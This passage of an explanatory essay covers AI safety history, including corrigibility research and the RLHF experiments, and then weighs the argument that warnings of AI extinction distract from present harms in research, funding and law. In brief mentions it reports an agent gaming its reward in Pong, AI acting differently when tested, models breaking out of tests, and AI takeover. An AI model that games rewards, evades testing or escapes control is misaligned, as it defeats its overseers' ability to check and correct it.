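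Some of the early work has lasted. Soares and colleagues set out five conditions for a "corrigible" AI, one that lets people correct it or shut it down, and Nayebi (2026) still uses them as a starting point. In a discussion of a fundraiser held by MIRI (2025), one employee called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk" at the time because many of its ideas became basic to how people in AI discuss agency. But an early contributor to the mathematics, commenting on former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened?*, says the work is extremely fun but has little connection to the AI systems companies are building now. So far the early work has given the field concepts and open problems more than working methods.

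The method that companies adopted came from experiments on existing systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train AI to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define or demonstrate. Ng and Russell had published a paper in 2000 on working out someone's goals from their behaviour, but that approach needs a person who can show the AI what to do. Nobody can do that for some tasks, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

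Instead, a person watches pairs of video clips of the AI's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip. A second neural network learns to give the clips scores that predict these choices:

chance that a person prefers clip A = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the scores of clips A and B. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the network predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time, and if A scores 3 points higher, 95 percent. The AI is then trained to get high scores, and people compare clips of its new behaviour.

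With 700 human comparisons, the AI did nearly as well on most of the simulated robot tasks as when the researchers gave it the true score. It learned the backflip from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In other tests, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons instead of people. When the program made all the comparisons at the start, an AI playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Five thousand comparisons took people about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

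The low cost was important. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. OpenAI completed its first project applying the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models in 2019, and later used it to train ChatGPT. Newer methods build on RLHF, such as Constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from an AI that follows written principles. None of these methods is a complete solution. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to revert to behaviour they learned before this kind of training.

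RLHF may also have brought the danger closer. In a reply to Christiano, Oliver Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano answered that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that somebody would eventually have developed RLHF. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

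Ngo sides with Habryka in a 2026 sequel, also called *What just happened?* He cites an OpenAI test in which people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback (RLHF) to those of a model more than 100 times its size. The test is good evidence that RLHF made AI more useful, but it does not show how long others would have taken to develop it. If others would have developed it soon anyway, Christiano did little to speed up AI, but he also gave safety only a short head start.

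The 2017 experiments came only five years before ChatGPT, which fits Hanson's view that control work done very early is mostly wasted. But Ngo notes that Christiano had been active since 2010 on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing and MIRI's community-building, and had written several Agent Foundations papers. MIRI may have contributed more to today's methods by attracting people to the subject than through its own research. Some of the people the field attracted also helped AI companies move faster, so building the field was not clearly good for safety.

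### How far the cases can be trusted

Cheap monitoring and broadly useful research did better in these cases than detailed plans or drastic measures. Telescopes and better wheat were worth paying for under many forecasts. MIRI's 2017 project depended on a particular theory, and forced sterilisation harmed people whether or not Ehrlich was right. Ngo credits MIRI with a plan that failed gracefully, because MIRI wanted to understand intelligence before building anything. The failure used up money and researchers' time, but it did not injure millions of people.

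Four cases are very few, though. Even if cheap measures did better than drastic ones only half the time, four cases picked at random would all favour the cheap ones 1 time in 16. These four were not picked at random either. Ehrlich's book is famous because it was so wrong, and few people remember quiet preparations that turned out to be useless. The result of AI safety research is not yet known. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) guesses that people have done 10 to 20 percent of the necessary work in 25 years, but it relies on chatbots' estimates of the labour involved.

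Climate change also shows the danger of relying on cheap measures alone. Scientists monitored the problem well and built a large research field, but emissions still doubled because cutting them required governments to do something expensive. The Indian campaign was cruel and badly suited to its goal of preventing a famine. A long halt to AI development would not necessarily be cruel or badly suited to its goal, so the campaign doesn't show that every drastic measure is a mistake.

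AI may also be harder to monitor than asteroids, because an AI system may behave differently when it can tell that people are testing it.

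## Does concern about a distant disaster draw attention from present harms?

Even modest preparation for an AI catastrophe takes money and people that could go towards reducing the harms AI is already causing. Governments use AI to track people by their faces, criminals use it for fraud, and companies use biased software to make decisions about people. Some critics, like Ng, prefer to work on nearer problems. Others make a stronger claim, usually called the distraction argument, that talk of a far-off disaster leads people to neglect present harms.

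### The case against making extinction a priority

Hardly anyone disputes that governments can pass only so many laws a year, that researchers can study only so many risks, and that funders have to choose. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues in the magazine *Noema*, argues that this would take limited resources from work on privacy, biased decisions and lost jobs, and from problems outside AI such as climate change. Richards and his colleagues want research on extinction to continue, but as a lower priority than more likely harms.

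They also claim that putting extinction first may make known harms harder to deal with, while focusing on known harms does not make extinction harder to prevent. But if time is limited, as they assume, hours spent on biased software can't be spent on preventing an AI takeover. Focusing on known harms is harmless only if extinction is so unlikely that neglecting it matters very little, or if work on present harms would prevent it anyway. They believe both, so their argument depends on their low estimate of the risk.

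In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that a company risks none of its profits by warning about superintelligence. In their view, business continues if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. A rule against discrimination, however, could cost the company money this year. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives, who point to dangers that have not happened yet, with the cigarette makers of 1953, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research.

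This may describe some companies' motives, but companies' interests differ, and a warning that suits a company can still be correct. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Nick Clegg used the distraction argument when he was a senior executive at Meta. OpenAI opposed state bills on the most powerful models before it endorsed one in Illinois, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), so it evidently did not regard such rules as harmless.

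The distraction argument can mean that the public worries less about present harms, that money and research move away from them, or that lawmakers neglect them. These claims need different evidence, since voters could keep worrying about fraud while a government cut its fraud team.

### What the public worries about

The best evidence about the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the US, the second had 3,000 split equally between the US and the UK, and the third had 4,800 in the US. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten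 all the news items in the style of the New York Times so that their tone would be the same.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
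| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for the large number of tests, only the two effects in the top row and the +0.18 were statistically significant. Only the 0.42-point fall in Study 2 looks like distraction, but it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and did not reappear in the larger third study. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

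These are good experiments, but reading five headlines in one afternoon is different from following the news for years. The ratings also don't make participants choose between dangers, since they can give every one a 9 out of 10. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), more carefully treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

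Search data also give little sign of distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of Google searches in 2023, when warnings of extinction were in the news. Interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew. But ChatGPT had made people curious about AI in general, and searches about present harms might have grown faster without the warnings.

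If anything, campaigners who fear extinction may need to talk about present harms to get people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI. They say that years of warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement.

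### Where research and money go

Research at AI companies has shifted in the direction critics describe. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and their work on bias declined. Only 4 percent of their papers covered topics such as misinformation, persuasion, or the use of AI in medicine and finance.

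Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives rather than fear of extinction. Alignment research also makes a chatbot more useful, as RLHF did, while research on how a product harms its users can embarrass the company or help someone sue it. The figure for universities was only 6 percent, so they neglect these subjects too.

Across the wider field, neither AI safety research nor AI ethics research has displaced the other. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to sort 6,442 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. Totals for the whole period can't show whether ethics research would have grown more without competition from safety. The two subjects could compete for researchers' time, because about half of the authors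 with two or more papers had worked on both.

The evidence on money is weaker still. Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research. That is a lot for a small field, but it does not show that the money was taken from work on present harms. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for its work on global health, so the same donors might otherwise have bought malaria nets rather than audits of hiring software. That would still be a loss to people suffering now, though not the one critics of AI usually have in mind. Meanwhile, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million in November 2023 for work on AI's present harms. A proper test would establish what funders would have paid for without warnings about extinction, and nobody seems to have done one.

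The UK's AI Safety Institute is the clearest case of an institution shifting its focus away from research on bias. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set it up in 2023, he wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

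Concern about serious risks probably contributed to the institute dropping bias from its priorities, but so did politics and the wish for growth. The new priorities still included present harms, namely fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, alongside chemical and biological weapons. In a letter to a committee of the UK Parliament (2025), the technology minister, Peter Kyle, wrote that others were dealing with bias. Fortune (2025) quotes him presenting the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

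### What lawmakers do

US officials write about present harms much more often than about AI escaping human control. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model's classification of 684 federal documents, including proposed laws, dated from January 2020 to January 2026. The table shows how many documents mention each risk and how many set out measures against it in detail.

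| Risk | Mention it | Give detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |

Fewer than 6 percent of the documents mention AI pursuing its own goals. Dangerous capabilities receive more attention than discrimination, which gives critics some support. Environmental harm gets almost no detailed treatment, but officials mention an AI takeover just as rarely, so concern about a takeover is unlikely to have crowded it out. Counting what officials write doesn't measure how well they protect people, and the count leaves out general laws against fraud or discrimination that also apply to AI.

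State lawmakers show a similar pattern. Of the 2025 state bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), 11.7 percent were about automated and other high-risk decisions and 9.6 percent were about employment, compared with 5.4 percent about AI safety and 2.9 percent about frontier or foundation models, the large general-purpose systems. According to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), states had enacted 109 AI laws that year by July. Fourteen covered companion chatbots, mostly to protect children and people at risk of self-harm.

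Laws against algorithmic bias have fared much worse. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado replaced its pioneering 2024 law with a narrower one. Over roughly the same period, California, New York and Illinois passed the laws on the most powerful models that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The timing is weak evidence that one trend caused the other, because the opposition to Colorado's law had little to do with fear of extinction. Critics objected that the law would hamper innovation, as National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) explains, and President Trump had ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were too burdensome.

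The same problem weakens Kayser-Bril's main example. Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in September 2023 and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) attributes the Act's delay to worries about innovation and competitiveness. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that European negotiators have since agreed to simplify parts of the Act.

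Lawmakers have kept addressing present harms despite warnings about human extinction, although they might have done more without those warnings. To find out, someone would have to compare legislatures that differed only in how much they had heard about extinction.

### Does the argument hold up?

Swoboda and colleagues divide the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

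They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the boom and the fear. Executives in other industries have dominated policy debates too, usually by playing down risks. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. As for the second premise, attention to one danger from AI can lead people to notice others. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

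Critics can fairly answer that some of this evidence is out of date. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias and fraud, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. California has since passed a law on frontier models. The warnings may also have had these effects even though there is little evidence that they did.

The best reply is that Richards and colleagues need only a fixed budget for their argument, not any of the four effects. Public interest in AI can keep growing for a while, but a committee with $10 million to award this year cannot spend it twice. This makes the distraction argument hard to refute but also much less distinctive, because every cause competes with every other in this way. The committee still has to compare how much good each use of the money would do.

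### Measures that serve both concerns

Some spending helps with both present harms and distant disasters. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate against larger threats. If they are right, protecting rights now would also reduce existential risk, though nobody has measured by how much.

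Incident reporting is a more direct example. A single system could collect reports of chatbots that encourage self-harm and of models that break out of their tests, as some did in 2026. It has to cover less powerful AI too, however. The state laws on frontier models include incident reporting, but a rule limited to the most powerful models will not uncover bias in a small company's hiring software.

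Testing can also serve both purposes. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier models, starting in 2028, according to the Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026). A California bill would make companies assess the risks of companion chatbots before releasing them. Tests for manipulation would be useful for both, and Richards and colleagues support research on detecting it. Roytburg and Miller see a similar overlap between ethics researchers who want automated decisions to be transparent and safety researchers who study how models work inside. Yet 83 percent of the collaborations they counted were within one group.

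Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Since January 2026, a company in California cannot defend itself in court by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule helps people injured by chatbots now, and it gives companies a reason to keep control of more independent systems later. Liability is much weaker against the worst outcomes, because nobody can sue after extinction and even a smaller disaster could cost more than the company is worth.

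### Where the two compete

A measure that serves both concerns may still do less for each than a specialised one. Suppose $10 million does 10 units of good against present harms if spent on bias audits, 10 units against catastrophe if spent on alignment research, and 6 units against each if spent on incident reporting. Someone who values the two equally should choose incident reporting, which scores 12 against 10 for either alternative. Someone who values work against catastrophe twice as much should choose alignment research, which scores 20 against 18 for incident reporting. Someone who values it half as much should choose the audits, which score 10 against 9. Shared measures are a good compromise between people whose priorities are fairly close, but people whose priorities differ more will still disagree about what to fund.

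A measure against one harm can make another harder to address. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing AI models openly. These limits might stop a dangerous system from spreading beyond anyone's control, but they would also make models harder for outsiders to inspect and could protect large companies from competition. Swoboda and colleagues mention cleaning training data, which may reduce bias but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

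Legislation can involve a similar trade. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 that would set national rules for frontier models in exchange for blocking some state laws on AI development for three years. Much of the states' other AI legislation would remain in force.
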